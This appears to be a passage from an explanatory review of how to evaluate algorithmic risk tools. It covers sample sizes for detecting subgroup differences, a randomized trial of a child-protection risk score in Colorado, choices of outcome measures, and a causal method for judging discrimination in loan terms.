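Suppose a trial has N people in two equal arms, and the outcome has the same variance, σ², throughout. The estimate of the overall effect then has a variance of 4σ²/N. If a share p of the people belong to one group, the estimate for that group has a variance of 4σ²/(pN), and the estimate for everyone else has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − p)N). To find the variance of the difference between the two estimates, add their variances:

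4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/N × 1/(p(1 − p)).

A trial therefore needs 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many people to detect a difference in effect between the groups as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Suppose about 40% of people have the outcome, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 3,000 people. Detecting a five-point difference between groups takes many more:

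| One group's share of the trial | Times the sample for an overall effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 19,000 |
| 4% | 26 | 78,000 |

A system's effects on two groups will often differ by less than its overall effect. If the difference were 2.5 points, the sample would have to be another four times larger, which is more than 300,000 people when one group makes up 4%. Recruiting equal numbers from each group would reduce the multiple from 26 to four, but an agency can do this only if it serves enough people from the smaller group.

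In the early Dane County data, 47% of defendants were non-white, which is close to the even split that makes a comparison between two groups most precise. But by this formula, an estimate of zero for the racial difference in the PSA's effect on new crime would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The PSA could have widened or narrowed the racial gap in new crime by that much without the trial detecting it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, which is fair for detecting a large overall effect, but that doesn't mean it could detect a moderate effect on a racial gap. The final analysis uses more cases, but its finding of no significant racial differences is still weaker evidence than its finding of similar overall crime rates.

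### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county whose child-protection agency investigates about 30% of the reports it receives. Teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The developers trained the tool on about 500,000 past records from across the state. It relies mostly on a family's history with the agency and does not use race, ethnicity, disability or the new allegation.

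The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022. It randomized whether a team could see the scores for a household, and a family reported again stayed in the same arm. One team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores after the team heard the new report. The investigators who later visited families had no access to the tool. Teams could ignore it, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

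Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect:

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
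| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

None of these six reductions is significant at the 5% level on its own, but an index that combines the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills registered the outcomes in advance but not a way to combine them, and a simple count of relevant visits gives a p-value of 0.10. The evidence that the tool protected children is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. It is stronger because children whose teams tried to look up a score and found it unavailable did no better than children in the control group.

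Teams with the tool seem to have become better at choosing which families to visit. The agency did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores, but investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, a marginally significant difference. Because random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, this suggests that teams with the tool left fewer children in danger without a visit. These teams' notes also referred more often to family structure and changes over time, so the score may have saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history.

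Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered significantly more harm than other children, and Black children appeared to as well. The estimates imply that the tool reduced these disparities by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how the statistical software handled variables with the same name. Grimon and Mills argue that the estimates are still informative for someone who initially considers every effect between a 200% reduction and a 200% increase equally likely. Such a person could mostly rule out that the tool had widened the disparities by ethnicity, sex and income. Someone who expected a small effect would learn less.

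The trial included only 170 Black children, or 3.6% of the total. By the formula above, detecting a difference between the effect on Black children and the effect on others takes about 29 times the sample needed to detect an overall effect of the same size. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the effects would have to differ by about 0.26 standard deviations to be significant, more than five times the overall effect.

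Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, so this would be an important benefit even if it did not change anyone's health. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so one different decision could change a rate by more than four percentage points. Grimon and Mills found no sign that Black children with low scores suffered more harm as a result, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

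The tool's training data are probably biased, because they record which children agencies removed from their homes, and agencies across the United States have long investigated Black families more often than others. Yet the trial showed no sign that introducing the tool widened disparities, and for some groups it probably narrowed them. So a system trained on biased data will not necessarily make an institution less fair. The result also depends on how biased the institution's decisions already were and on what information its staff have that the tool lacks. A low score may have reassured workers who would otherwise have overestimated the danger to a Black child.

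The trial compares the tool with the county's old procedure, so it cannot show that the bias was harmless. The same tool with better data might have done more good. Calculations by Grimon and Mills also suggest that if the agency had simply investigated the children with the highest scores, it would have protected children less well and investigated Hispanic and low-income children more disproportionately. Workers and the tool appear to have corrected some of each other's biases.

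Interference is possible here because the agency cannot visit every family, so visits to families with scores might have reduced visits to families without them. Grimon and Mills checked whether children in the control group did worse on days when more of the other reported families had scores. They found no evidence of this, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

### Which outcome, and for how long?

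Grimon and Mills used hospital records because the agency's own records depend on who decides to report a family. With the tool, new reports to the agency fell by about 5%. Reports from the police fell by 12.5%, while reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%. None of these changes was statistically significant. An evaluator who used only reports from educators might have thought the tool was making children less safe.

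Using arrests as a measure causes similar difficulties in studies of bail, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Missed court dates are less affected by policing, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use them. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds for several imperfect measures. Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw, and rearrests and new convictions may share one.

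The date when counting starts also matters. An investigator who visits a neglected child may send the child to hospital for an old injury, so a successful investigation can at first look like an increase in harm. Grimon and Mills so began counting hospital visits 30 days after a family entered the trial. The end date was harder to choose because children who entered in the last few months had little time to be hurt or protected, and their results show no effect. When Grimon and Mills included only children from the first year, the reduction in harm grew from 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. They could not follow the two arms separately for much longer, because the agency made the tool available for all families when the trial ended.

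A short trial can also overstate a benefit that fades. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite research in which a risk assessment reduced pretrial detention at first, but the reduction shrank after a few months. An agency that plans to use a score for ten years has reason to keep a small randomised control group after the main trial ends.

### Decisions with more than two options

Most of these methods treat a decision as yes or no. A bank that approves 80% of women and 80% of men looks even-handed by such methods, even if it lends women $30,000 and men $40,000. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to examine the terms of a decision, such as the size and length of a loan, and their effects.

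Researchers often include a loan's terms among the borrower's characteristics, alongside income and savings. Majumdar and colleagues separate them because the bank chooses the terms, and may choose them unfairly. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the terms a borrower would have received if they had been of the other sex. The difference from the actual terms is the total effect of sex on the terms.
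2. Repeat the calculation with the borrower's income and other circumstances unchanged, to find the direct effect.
3. Give the real borrower each set of alternative terms in the model, and estimate whether they would have repaid.

In 2017 mortgage data from New York, the first step suggests that women would typically have received loans about $29,000 larger if they had been men. The second step gives a difference of about $7,000, so most of the disparity comes through income and other characteristics. In Texas, the figures are about $19,000 and $3,000.

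The third step can change which group seems to be at a disadvantage. In a German dataset, men received larger and longer loans than they would have received as women. Majumdar and colleagues estimate that on the terms they would have received as women, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, while 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. If 30 of every 100 men defaulted, the change in terms would prevent about 2.4 of those defaults and cause about 0.7 new ones, leaving a total of about 28. The men's apparently generous terms may therefore have harmed some of them. Women may also have been harmed if they needed more money than the bank would lend. A study would have to measure both defaults and loan size to detect both kinds of harm.

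These figures estimate what would have happened to individuals, so they have the same weakness as other counterfactual claims. They assume that the data include everything that affects both the terms and repayment, and that women and men in similar circumstances sometimes receive similar terms. The repayment data also leave out anyone who didn't take out a loan, whether because the bank rejected them or because they turned down a bad offer.

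Majumdar and colleagues point out that banks can check some of the estimates, because they control the terms. A bank could randomly offer some men the smaller, shorter loans that the model recommends and see whether more of them repay. Such a trial would need many borrowers. If the bank tested six sets of terms instead of two, each group would contain a sixth of the borrowers rather than half, so comparing any two sets would take three times as many borrowers in total. Testing whether the effects differed between women and men would take even more.
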